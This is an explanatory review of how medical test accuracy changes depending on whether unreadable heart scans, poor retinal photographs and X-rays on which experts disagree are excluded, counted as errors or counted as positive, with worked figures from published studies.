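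## Heart scans that could not be read

Studies of heart scans come close to providing that comparison, because several published enough data to calculate accuracy with and without the unreadable cases. In these studies, doctors rather than software read the results of coronary CT angiography, an X-ray scan of the arteries that supply the heart, taken after an injection of dye. Doctors use it to look for obstructive coronary disease, which most studies define as a narrowing of at least half an artery's width. The reference label comes from invasive angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart and injects the dye there. A CT scan that shows no obstructive disease can spare a patient that procedure.

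### Why some scans are unreadable

The heart moves during the scan, and a fast or irregular heartbeat blurs the image. Calcium in the artery walls looks larger on the scan than it is, and can hide the channel the blood flows through. Gallo, Campanile and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography in Ruling Out Significant Coronary Artery Disease*, studied 95 candidates for a replacement heart valve, with an average age of 78, at a hospital in Salerno. Twenty-eight of their scans (29%) were unreadable. The cause was heavy calcium in 11 scans, stents (metal tubes that hold an artery open) in 8, motion in 5, weak dye in 3 and image noise in 1.

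Unreadable scans are less common among ordinary patients with chest pain. In *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, Haase, Schlattmann and colleagues (2019) pooled the records of 5,332 such patients from 65 studies, leaving out anyone with a stent or a bypass. They found that 10.4% of the scans were unreadable. The rate was 11.5% on scanners with up to 64 rows of detectors and 2.9% on those with more rows, which cover more of the heart at once.

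### Four ways to count them

An accuracy study normally sorts patients into a 2×2 table of positive and negative results for people with and without the disease. A 3×2 table adds a row for unreadable results. The counts below are calculated from the totals and percentages that Gallo and colleagues report.

| CT result | Patients with obstructive disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 19 | 9 |
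| Negative | 1 | 38 |
| Unreadable | 7 | 21 |

To calculate sensitivity and specificity, the analyst has to decide what to do with the bottom row. Most diagnostic studies drop inconclusive results or apply another simple rule, according to Stahlmann and colleagues. One such rule counts every unreadable scan as positive, and another counts every one as negative. The strictest rule, *intention to diagnose*, counts each as an error: a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if the patient doesn't. Ma and colleagues reverse this rule once, calling diseased patients false positives, which is impossible by definition, but they state it correctly later in the same paragraph.

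The choice makes a large difference for the 95 patients in Salerno:

| Rule for unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 95% | 81% | 85% |
| Call them positive | 96% | 56% | 67% |
| Call them negative | 70% | 87% | 82% |
| Count them as errors | 70% | 56% | 60% |

Counting unreadable scans as positive credits the test with finding disease in seven patients in whom no reader saw it, while counting them as negative credits it with clearing 21 healthy patients whom no reader could clear. The intention-to-diagnose approach gives the test no credit for any of these patients.

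### How much the scores change

Schütz (2013) applied the strict rule to published studies in a doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* ("The six-cell table combined with an intention-to-diagnose approach"), which grew out of a 2012 paper with Peter Schlattmann and Marc Dewey. They found 120 eligible studies of coronary CT, but only 26, with 2,298 patients, had the data needed to fill in both kinds of table. Counting unreadable scans as errors instead of dropping them lowered sensitivity from 98.2% to 92.7% and AUC from 0.99 to 0.93. The positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is among diseased people than among healthy ones, fell from 9.1 to 4.4. They concluded that the strict count gives a more realistic picture of how the test can perform in a clinic.

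Ma and colleagues reanalysed the same 26 studies under all four rules.

| Rule for unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Call them positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Call them negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Count them as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Dropping the unreadable scans raises sensitivity by 6 points and specificity by 11 compared with the strict count. These gaps are the largest possible overestimates, because the strict count, intention to diagnose, gives the worst case. Calling the unreadable scans positive gives the best case for sensitivity, and calling them negative gives the best case for specificity. Sensitivity on all patients must therefore lie between about 92% and 98%, and specificity between about 76% and 89%. The figures from readable scans are close to the top of both ranges. The gaps imply that roughly 6% of the diseased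 patients and 13% of the healthy ones had unreadable scans.

The later and larger data set of Haase and colleagues shows a similar effect. AUC was 0.949 with unreadable scans excluded and 0.897 with them counted as errors. The second method gave 1,050 errors in 5,332 patients, and more than half of those errors (554) were unreadable scans.

Dropping the unreadable scans also hides most of the benefit of better equipment. The counts in the same data set give these accuracies:

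| Scanner | Unreadable scans dropped | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 detector rows | 89.6% | 79.3% |
| More than 64 detector rows | 91.1% | 88.5% |

A hospital that looked only at readable scans would see a gain of 1.5 points from the newer machines and might keep the old ones. The main advantage of the newer machines was that unreadable scans fell from 11.5% to 2.9%, so far fewer patients went home without a result. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, and only 558 people had the newer kind of scan, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

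Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence, because studies that handle unreadable scans differently may also differ in many other ways. *The Diagnostic Performance of Coronary Artery Angiography with 64-MSCT and Post 64-MSCT* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 91 studies. The positive likelihood ratio was 7.4 in studies that included unreadable segments of artery and 11.2 in studies that did not report including them. The handling of unreadable results was the only item on the review's quality checklist that explained a significant part of the variation between studies. Li and colleagues also mention an earlier review that found no such difference, possibly because the scanners in its studies produced few unreadable segments.

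The strict count does not necessarily change which test performs best. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a later analysis from Haase and colleagues' collaboration, also counted unreadable CT scans as errors. CT still did better than an electrocardiogram taken during exercise and than SPECT, which uses a radioactive tracer to show blood flow in the heart.

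### The case for dropping them

Ma and colleagues object that intention to diagnose replaces one possible bias with a certain one. A missing result, in their view, is a gap in the data, and filling every gap with a mistake will make almost any test look worse than it is. If scans are missing at random, then among people with the disease, whether a scan is readable has nothing to do with whether it would have come out positive. It follows that

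Pr(positive, given diseased and readable) = Pr(positive, given diseased)

The left side is the sensitivity among patients with readable scans, and the right side is the sensitivity among all patients. The same step works for specificity, so dropping the unreadable scans leaves both measures unbiased. Dropping them can still distort the estimated share of diseased patients, which Ma and colleagues correct with a statistical model. For the 26 heart-scan studies, the estimated share was 47.8% with the model and 49.3% when they dropped the unreadable scans, while sensitivity and specificity barely changed.

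They tested the rules on artificial data with known right answers. The imaginary test had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and a quarter of the patients were ill. For each of three patterns of missing results, they generated 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies each. The table converts their relative errors into the average sensitivity and specificity a researcher would have reported.

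| Results missing among diseased / healthy patients | Drop: sensitivity, specificity | Count as errors: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 70%, 90% | 61%, 79% |
| 10% / 20% | 70%, 90% | 61%, 70% |
| 20% / 10% | 70%, 90% | 55%, 80% |

Dropping the missing results gave the right answer every time. Counting them as errors lowered sensitivity and specificity by 9 to 20 points, and the 95% confidence intervals gave a false impression of precision. With 10% of results missing in both groups, only a third of the intervals for sensitivity contained the true value, and none of those for specificity did. Counting the missing results as positive or as negative overstated one measure and understated the other.

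This is a good argument against treating the strict figure as an estimate of how well doctors read heart scans. But the simulation cannot show that dropping unreadable scans is safe, because Ma and colleagues built the missing-at-random assumption into all three patterns. They recommend dropping the scans only when that assumption is plausible, and say the size and direction of the bias are hard to predict when the assumption fails.

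The argument also requires every unreadable scan to have a result that it "would have" given. This requirement is reasonable for a patient who moved, because a second scan might well be readable. Ma and colleagues say that researchers can properly ignore a failed test if doctors repeat it and get a result. The requirement is less reasonable for a patient whose artery is encased in calcium, because the artery will look the same on the next scan and the test has no hidden result to estimate.

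### Whether unreadable scans would have been harder to judge

Dropping unreadable scans inflates measured accuracy only if whatever makes them unreadable also makes readable scans harder to judge. Calcium is the most likely cause. *Computed tomography angiography versus Agatston score for diagnosis of coronary artery disease* cites an international study, CORE-64, in which CT was significantly less accurate in patients with calcium scores above 600. The valve patients in Salerno had an average calcium score of almost 2,000. Haase and colleagues found that the test was least accurate in people over 75, who also had more calcium than younger patients. The difference in accuracy remained when they dropped the unreadable scans, so age or calcium seems to have made even the readable ones harder to judge.

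Li and colleagues found the opposite for calcium. The positive likelihood ratio was 11.5 in studies with an average calcium score above 400, and 7.2 in studies with a lower average. But it is hard to tell from a study's average which of its patients the readers got wrong, and fewer than half of the 91 studies reported calcium.

Motion fits the assumption better. In Haase and colleagues' data, heart rate was the only factor significantly associated with an unreadable scan. Women's hearts beat faster than men's during the scan, and the test was less accurate for women when unreadable scans were counted as errors (AUC 0.874, against 0.907 for men). When those scans were excluded, the difference was no longer significant. Fast heartbeats apparently made some women's scans unreadable without making the remaining scans noticeably harder to read.

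A trial of landiolol, a short-acting drug that slows the heart, gives a more direct test because it randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. In *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study*, doctors could read 59% of the scans on placebo and 77% at the higher dose. Specificity on the readable scans was 81% on placebo and 96% on the drug. This difference in specificity is based on 46 healthy patients and could easily be due to chance. If it is real, motion also causes errors on scans that doctors consider readable, and the assumption fails for motion too.

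So the assumption is fairly plausible for ordinary patients with chest pain, whose scans fail mainly because of motion, but it is doubtful for old patients with heavily calcified arteries.

Even where the assumption fails, doctors' true reading skill may be closer to the figure from readable scans than to the strict one. Suppose that doctors forced to guess would have cleared only 60% of the healthy patients with unreadable scans, compared with 87% of the others. Since 13% of healthy patients had unreadable scans, the figure from readable scans would be too high by 0.13 × 27, or about 3.5 points. Specificity on all patients would be 84%, well above the 76% from intention to diagnose.

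### Reading accuracy and usefulness to patients

A patient with an unreadable scan has had the radiation and the dye but still has no diagnosis. Doctors can use the accuracy on readable scans to judge how far to trust a result, but a hospital can't use it to predict how many of its patients will get one. The same problem arises when AI screens eye photographs and some are too poor to grade.

Gallo and colleagues reported results both ways for individual arteries as well as for patients. Of the 285 arteries they examined, 78 were unreadable, and they counted all 78 as positive in the second analysis.

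| | Unreadable arteries dropped | Unreadable arteries called positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 66% |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 27% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

The negative predictive value, the chance that a negative result is right, could not have changed. This rule never counts an unreadable artery as negative, so the negative results are the same in both columns. The unchanged value is therefore not evidence that CT works well on difficult arteries. The other two figures fell because most of the unreadable arteries were healthy. The reported percentages imply that only about 9 of the 78 had a serious narrowing, so counting them all as positive added nearly 70 false alarms.

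Calling unreadable arteries positive is still a reasonable rule here, because doctors send a patient with an unreadable scan for invasive angiography, just as they would after a positive result. Counting the 28 unreadable patient scans as errors instead would lower the negative predictive value from 97% to 83%, but that figure would describe a hospital that sent home seven people with blocked arteries and unreadable scans.

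The false alarms also matter less than an accuracy of 66% suggests. All of these patients needed a CT scan anyway to plan the valve operation, and without a reading of their heart arteries they would normally have had the invasive test as well. The more useful measure for them is how many can skip that test. Readers correctly cleared 38 patients, which is 57% of those with readable scans but only 40% of all 95, and wrongly cleared one. A hospital planning its angiography lists needs the 40% figure, though it may not hold elsewhere because the study was small and came from one hospital. The readers may also have known the answer for 51 of the patients, who had their CT scan after the invasive test, but Gallo and colleagues got similar results when they left those patients out.

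How unreadable scans are counted can affect which patients with chest pain are offered CT. Haase and colleagues considered CT appropriate if a positive result left a patient with more than a 50% chance of disease and a negative one with less than 15%. When they counted unreadable scans as errors, CT met both conditions for patients whose chance of disease before the scan was between 7% and 67%. At 7%, a positive result meant a 51% chance of disease. Excluding the unreadable scans raised that figure to 68%, which would have made CT seem suitable for patients at even lower risk.

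Researchers can also avoid the choice by keeping "unreadable" as a separate result. *Diagnostic accuracy and utility of coronary CT angiography with consideration of unevaluable results* (2016) did this for 30 studies with 3,422 patients. On scanners with at least 64 detector rows, about 2.5% of diseased patients and 7.5% of healthy ones had unreadable scans. This may be because a reader needs to see only one narrowing clearly to call a scan positive, but must see every artery to call it negative. An unreadable scan is therefore weak evidence against disease. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease before the scan, the likelihood ratios in the analysis imply a chance of about 90% after a positive scan, 30% after an unreadable one and 2% after a negative one. A patient with a 30% chance still needs another test, as the analysis recommends.

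The share of all patients who get a correct answer is the more useful measure for deciding how to run the scans. In the landiolol trial, it rose from 50% on placebo to 74% at the higher dose. On readable scans alone, doctors were right about 29 of 34 patients on placebo and 39 of 41 at that dose, but this leaves out the 24 patients on placebo and 12 on the drug whose scans gave no answer.

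## Retinal screening software and poor-quality photographs

The doctors in the heart-scan studies gave no answer when they could not read a scan, so nobody knows how often they would have been right. Retinal screening software often gives an answer even when the photograph is very poor. If researchers also give patients a proper eye examination, they can measure the software's accuracy on the poor photographs that other studies exclude.

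The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The damage can go unnoticed for years and may lead to blindness, but treatment can often prevent blindness if doctors find the damage early. People with diabetes therefore need regular photographs of their retinas, but many countries have too few specialists to examine them all.

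Some programs look for particular signs of damage. The Danish program RetinaLyze counts red spots on the retina and reports green for none, yellow for a few and red for more than three. Other programs are neural networks trained on photographs graded by specialists. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result wait until their next screening.

### Why clinic photographs are often poor

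The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, so a small pupil gives a dark or partial picture. Eye clinics widen the pupil with drops, but general practices usually don't, because the drops are uncomfortable and take time to work. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic accuracy* (Piyasena, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) covers studies in which people graded the photographs. On average, 18% of the images were unreadable without drops and 6% with them.

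Cataract, a clouding of the lens, also blocks the view. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Scheetz, Koca and colleagues, 2021) tested a program in five Australian clinics that did not use pupil-dilating drops. Of 33 patients with unreadable or missing photographs, 21 had small pupils and 7 had cataracts. The median age of these 33 patients was 65, compared with 56 for the other patients. They had typically had diabetes for 20 years rather than 13, which gave them more time to develop retinopathy.

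Lighting and equipment also affect how many photographs are unreadable. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, report that bad lighting and power problems made 26% of images unreadable at an Indian health centre. A dark room and sturdier equipment brought the figure below 5%. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that used Google's software, and found that local conditions affected how well it performed. A study that uses skilled photographers in an eye hospital may have far fewer unreadable images to exclude than a general practice using the same software would produce.

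### The Danish study

Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested RetinaLyze at ten general practices in northern Denmark in 2022 and 2023. Practice staff photographed patients with type 2 diabetes without pupil-widening drops, and the software read the images. About six weeks later, the same patients went to an eye clinic, where staff widened their pupils and took new photographs, which two eye specialists graded for retinopathy. Because the reference label came from the clinic photographs, the researchers could score the software even on images that nobody could read.

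Two other specialists checked the quality of the practices' images. They classed an image as unreadable if either of them thought it was, which excluded 62 of the 336 images in the analysis. Krogh and colleagues published the results with and without these images. Subtracting one set of counts from the other gives the results on the excluded images.

| | All 336 images | 274 readable images | 62 unreadable images |
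|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes found (sensitivity) | 14 of 19 (73.7%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Healthy eyes cleared (specificity) | 286 of 317 (90.2%) | 230 of 259 (88.8%) | 56 of 58 (96.6%) |
| Accuracy | 300 of 336 (89.3%) | 242 of 274 (88.3%) | 58 of 62 (93.5%) |

Excluding the unreadable images raised sensitivity by 6.3 points. But specificity fell slightly, to 88.8% (the paper prints 89.0%), and overall accuracy also fell. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that exclusion made the software look worse.

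This is probably because the software looks for red spots, which blur hides. It flagged 15% of the readable images but only 6% of the unreadable ones, so on the unreadable images it missed half the diseased eyes and raised very few false alarms. Its 93.5% accuracy on these images does not mean that it could read them. Only four of the 62 eyes were diseased, so a program that called every eye healthy would have had the same accuracy.

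These counts are far too small to show how much exclusion changes sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 51% to 88% on all images and from 52% to 96% on the readable ones. If the software had found three of the four diseased eyes in the excluded group instead of two, the difference would have shrunk from 6 percentage points to 1.

Even Krogh and colleagues' analysis of "all" images excluded those on which the two eye specialists disagreed about whether retinopathy was present. These made up about 5% of images, or nearly 20, about as many as the 19 diseased eyes that remained. The researchers acknowledge that excluding them may have made the software look more accurate than it is. They also excluded people over 70, partly because older eyes can be harder to photograph.

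### Filters in the analysis and in the clinic

Krogh and colleagues excluded poor images from one analysis to simulate a future programme that filters them out. The ten practices had no working filter. RetinaLyze can return a grey result for images of insufficient quality, but it never did. The researchers had trained practice staff to check each image themselves but had also told them that the software would catch poor ones, and a few staff relied on the software alone. The camera showed each new image for only two seconds, after which staff had to reopen it to look longer.

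The 80% sensitivity therefore applies to a practice with two image-quality specialists. Sensitivity in the real practices was 74%, and the software gave a green result to 58 of the 62 eyes with unreadable images. An evaluation can fairly exclude poor images only if the clinic will also identify them and do something else for those patients.

Other programs also let most poor images through. In the Indian study, human graders could not read the images of 50 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The software flagged four of the 50, none of which had a cataract. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* reports a better result, although its software still gave a reading for the images it had flagged.

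| Study | Cases that people could not read | Flagged by the software |
|---|---|---|
| Krogh and colleagues, Denmark | 68 images (62 of them in the analysis) | 0 |
| Duggal and colleagues, India | 50 eyes | 4 |
| Scheetz and colleagues, Australia | 33 patients (some images missing) | 4 |
| *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* | 8 patients | 6 |

Better filters exist. Krogh and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which the software missed only 16% of poor images. They also mention programs that reject images people can read, which sends patients for unnecessary retakes or referrals.

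Poor images that aren't filtered out can skew results toward either negative or positive. RetinaLyze classified most of them as healthy. The Australian program gave a positive result for 22 of the 33 patients with unreadable or missing images, compared with about a quarter of the other patients. Scheetz and colleagues found that many of the images the Australian program misclassified had shadows from eyelashes or irregularities in the lens, which may have led it to detect disease incorrectly. Excluding poor images could therefore hide missed disease in Denmark and needless referrals in Australia.

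The Indian results seem to follow the Danish pattern, although Duggal and colleagues report the opposite. They give a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%, and suggest that cataracts caused false alarms. But the software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so the software cannot have found 99.6% of the diseased eyes. The counts fit if the two figures are swapped, which would mean the software found about 65% of the diseased eyes and raised almost no false alarms.

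### A filter built into the product

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the program IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites. Partly because of the trial, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the program, the first AI system it allowed to diagnose patients without a doctor checking the result.

IDx-DR checks image quality within seconds and alerts the operator if the images aren't good enough. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops and tries up to three more times. At the first attempt, 65% of participants had a complete set of acceptable images, and 24% needed drops. By the end, the program had rejected the images of 33 of the 852 participants who had a reference label, or 3.9%.

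The trial left these 33 people out of sensitivity and specificity, although ten of them had the disease. Among the other 819, IDx-DR found 173 of 198 diseased patients (87%) and cleared 556 of 621 healthy ones (90%). A clinic that refers everyone whose images fail would send 183 of the 208 diseased patients to a specialist (88%) and clear 556 of the 644 healthy ones (86%). For such a clinic, excluding the 33 people therefore overstated specificity by about 3 percentage points and hardly changed sensitivity.

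This exclusion is much easier to defend than the Danish one because the product would also reject the patients excluded from the trial. The paper reports the share of patients who got a result alongside the accuracy figures, so a reader can work out what happens to everyone. A newer version for a handheld camera, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, keeps essentially the same quality check.

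A study can also leave out an image-quality check that users would have. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, tested a program in Dominica that normally prompts the operator to retake a poor image. The researchers ran it only after the clinics had finished, to keep its results from influencing the human grader, so nobody could retake an image in response to a prompt.

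Of the 587 patients in Dominica, 52 had unreadable images of both eyes. Kemp and colleagues set the reference label for these patients to "refer", because a specialist would need to see them. The program gave a positive result for 32 of the 52. Excluding these patients raised measured sensitivity from 77.5% to 81.4%. Specificity did not change, because none of the 52 counted as healthy.

Kemp and colleagues think that the figure excluding unreadable images better reflects how well the software performs, but that a screening programme has to count those patients. Their view is reasonable if the software's own check would have caught roughly the same images that the grader rejected, which the study did not test. The paper also reports that AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96 when the 52 patients were left out, but the 0.96 looks like an error. For software that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average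 of sensitivity and specificity, which is about 0.86 here.

### Excluding or referring

In *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, Uy, Fielding and colleagues (2023) pooled studies of AI screening in ordinary use. They left out all unreadable images because they thought including them could misrepresent the software's performance. The pooled sensitivity was 95% and the specificity 92%.

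Researchers also have a practical reason to exclude unreadable images. In many studies, the human graders look at the same photograph as the software, and if they can't read it, there is no reference label to score the software against. For this reason, *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm* left out the eight patients whose photographs were unreadable. The Danish and American researchers avoided the problem by taking separate photographs for the reference label, which costs more and requires patients to sit for a second set.

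Test results that exclude unreadable images mislead people who use them to plan a service. Uy and colleagues estimate that among 1,000 people with diabetes, 65 of whom need referral, the software would correctly refer 62, miss 3 and refer 75 others unnecessarily, making 137 referrals in all. But if 14% of patients have no readable photograph, as in Australia, and the clinic refers them all, the total rises to about 258, nearly twice as many as an eye clinic relying on the first estimate would expect.

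Under Australian guidelines, clinics should refer patients whose retinas they cannot see, so Scheetz and colleagues counted each rejection of an image by the software as a positive result. This rule had no effect on their main figures, a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7%. The software rejected the images of only four patients, and the researchers had already excluded all four because human graders could not read their images either. When the researchers included all 33 excluded patients, sensitivity could have been as low as 85.9% if all of them had the disease, and specificity as low as 76.1% if none did.

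Google's studies in Thailand handled unreadable photographs differently. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them readable. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later trial at Thai clinics, treated an unreadable image as a reason for referral. Of its 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, unreadable images or poor eyesight. This combined figure is useful for planning appointments, but it does not separate referrals for disease from referrals for bad photographs.

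Counting unreadable images as positive can make a test look better at finding disease than it is. Piyasena, Yip and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, scored the same photographs with and without counting unreadable ones as positive. They photographed 700 patients in Sri Lanka with and without pupil-dilating drops, and an eye specialist examined the patients directly to provide the reference label. The table gives the results for one of the two doctors who graded the photographs.

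| Photographs | Unreadable eyes | Unreadable excluded: sensitivity, specificity | Unreadable counted as positive: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without drops | 30% | 71%, 96% | 83%, 70% |
| With drops | 7% | 76%, 94% | 79%, 89% |

When unreadable images count as positive, the photographs taken without drops have the higher sensitivity, even though they are clearly worse. If every photograph were unreadable, this rule would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so it is safe only if readers look at both figures.

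The same trade-off appears in the Danish data. If the practices had identified all 62 unreadable images and referred every one, sensitivity would have been 84% and specificity 73%. They would have referred 103 eyes instead of 45 to find two more diseased eyes. Retaking the images, with drops if necessary, would probably have avoided many of those referrals.

The 2018 review also warns that counting unreadable images as positive can inflate accuracy, but this doesn't fully explain the example it gives. A study by Ahmed and colleagues had reported a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 100%. Without the unreadable images, the reviewers calculated a sensitivity of 85.7% (42 of 49) and a specificity of 86.6% (227 of 262). Removing those images could explain the lower sensitivity but not the lower specificity, because the recalculation includes 35 false alarms on readable images, which would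 have kept the original specificity below 100% too. The two sets of figures must differ in some other way, perhaps in what counted as disease.

### What became of the patients

Looker, Nyangoma and colleagues (2012), in *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland*, followed 47,090 people who had recently been diagnosed with diabetes and had attended a first screening. For 3,567 of them (7.6%), the photographs were unreadable and the database had no result from the screening programme's backup examination. At their next screening, 62% of these people had no retinopathy, 10% had it, and 28% had unreadable photographs again.

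Between 10% and 38% of this group had retinopathy, depending on how many of those with two unreadable photographs had it. Among the people whose second photographs were readable, 14% had it, compared with 19% of those whose first photographs were readable. In this population, an unreadable photograph was not a sign of retinopathy. The unreadable images may still not be missing at random in the sense that matters for a test score, because software can make more errors on a poor photograph even when the eye is healthy.

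The result may not apply to people who have had diabetes for longer. Only 1.9% of the Scottish patients with a readable result had retinopathy serious enough for referral. In the American trial, which defined disease differently, 30% of patients with rejected images had it, compared with 24% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, because only 33 patients had rejected images.

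The Scottish data support retaking an unreadable photograph before referring the patient. Seven in ten people with such a photograph had a readable one the next time, whereas an artery full of calcium will also spoil a repeat heart scan. Referring the other three in ten can be worthwhile even if they have no retinopathy. In the Sri Lankan study, 37 of the eyes whose photographs one doctor could not read needed urgent cataract surgery.

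But referral helps only if the patient goes. Duggal and colleagues referred 64 people and could confirm that nine had seen an eye specialist. Many of those who didn't go said it was harvest time. In Australia, Scheetz and colleagues referred 28 people for newly found problems, nine of them because of unreadable images. They reached 15 of the 28, and nine of those had gone. Scoring unreadable images as positive counts every diseased patient with a bad photograph as detected, including those who never see a specialist.

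## Chest X-rays, mammograms and skin images on which experts disagree

When test builders leave out a retinal photograph, it is usually because nobody can read it. Many other medical images are sharp and complete, but experts disagree about what they show. One radiologist may call a heart enlarged when another calls it normal, and two dermatologists may see different diseases in the same patch of skin. Test builders who leave out such images avoid deciding who is right.

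### How a single label hides a split vote

A majority vote gives each image a single reference label and discards the vote count. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) object in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image with six votes out of ten then counts the same as one with ten out of ten. When two readers disagree and a senior colleague adjudicates, the test set may also contain only the final decision, which hides the disagreement.

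The large public collections of chest X-rays mostly get their labels from software that reads the radiologists' written reports. These reports can express doubt, for example by saying that fluid around the lungs cannot be excluded. According to Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, CheXpert has a separate "uncertain" label for such findings, while ChestX-ray14 often turns them into a yes or a no. Rafferty and Rajan think that keeping the doubt is more faithful to clinical practice.

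The labelling software also makes plain mistakes. It labelled one X-ray "pneumonia" although the report said nothing suggested it. That item is faulty rather than ambiguous, so a test builder should correct or delete it. Although they prefer to preserve uncertainty, Rafferty and Rajan left out vague labels such as "infiltration" when they compared four collections, because they needed categories that meant the same thing in each.

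### Five hundred chest X-rays

Elangovan and colleagues measured how disputed images affect a comparison between doctors and AI. They used the 500 test X-rays of CheXpert, which come from Stanford's hospitals. Five radiologists had independently checked each X-ray for a list of findings, and their majority vote on each finding served as the reference label. Three other radiologists had judged the same images. The researchers then asked four language models that accept images as well as text whether the patient had each condition. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

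The three extra radiologists matched the label 95% of the time on average when the five labellers were unanimous, and 63% of the time when the labellers had split three to two. The 63% is close to the 60% expected from a three-to-two split. The same radiologists can therefore look excellent or mediocre depending on which images the test includes.

Many of the comparisons use a measure called *F1*, which combines sensitivity with *precision*, the share of positive results that are right:

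F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. It does not count healthy patients who are correctly cleared, so it depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a test set has many positive images, a program that answers "yes" every time can get a respectable F1.

The table shows Gemini 3's results for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and support devices (objects such as pacemakers and breathing tubes).

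| Finding and vote | Images | Accuracy: radiologists, Gemini 3 | F1: radiologists, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly, 5–0 | 162 | 98%, 91% | 0.70, 0.35 |
| Cardiomegaly, 4–1 | 196 | 79%, 72% | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Cardiomegaly, 3–2 | 142 | 66%, 63% | 0.64, 0.67 |
| Cardiomegaly, all | 500 | 81%, 75% | 0.68, 0.66 |
| Support devices, 5–0 | 345 | 98%, 72% | 0.98, 0.76 |
| Support devices, 4–1 | 105 | 90%, 77% | 0.93, 0.86 |
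| Support devices, 3–2 | 50 | 67%, 62% | 0.72, 0.75 |
| Support devices, all | 500 | 93%, 72% | 0.93, 0.78 |

For cardiomegaly, keeping only the unanimous images would inflate Gemini 3's accuracy from 75% to 91%. But it would also widen the model's F1 deficit relative to the radiologists, from 0.02 on all 500 images to 0.35 on the unanimous ones. Someone who saw only the overall F1 scores would conclude that Gemini 3 judges heart size about as well as a radiologist.

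Disputed images produce this apparent tie because they lower the radiologists' accuracy towards 60%, which a weak model can also reach. On unanimous images, the radiologists are almost always right, so the model's mistakes show up as a gap in accuracy.

### How much of the gap is real

The 0.35 gap for cardiomegaly is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 6 of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms among the 156 normal hearts. With so few positives, those false alarms make its precision very low. If half of the unanimous images had shown an enlarged heart, and sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, the F1 scores would have been about 0.87 for the radiologists and 0.76 for the model. The model's deficit in accuracy hardly changes, from 6 points on all images to 7 on the unanimous ones.

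Elangovan and colleagues calculate that an expert who matches the label 90% of the time can expect an F1 of 0.90 when half the images are positive, but only 0.15 when 1% are. They therefore want every F1 score published with the share of positive images.

Keeping only the images on which experts agree can remove a much larger share of positive cases than of normal ones. By majority vote, 151 of the 500 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, but only six of those were unanimous. A test limited to unanimous images would lose the other 145, along with just over half of the normal X-rays. It would then measure almost only how well a system recognises normal hearts.

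The results for support devices are much stronger evidence. The labels were unanimous for 345 images, 158 of which showed a device. Gemini 3's accuracy was 5 points below the radiologists' on images on which the labellers split three to two, and 26 points below on the unanimous ones. It reported a device in about half of the X-rays that all five labellers said had none.

On the 50 disputed images, the model's F1 was nevertheless slightly higher than the radiologists'. The published figures imply that it labeled 48 of them positive. A program that labeled all 50 positive would have scored 0.73, also above the radiologists' 0.72. Labeling every disputed cardiomegaly image positive would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as Gemini 3's.

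Gemini 3's accuracy for support devices was 72% both on all the images and on only those where the experts were unanimous. The unanimous images were no easier for the model than the rest, so excluding the others would not have inflated its measured accuracy.

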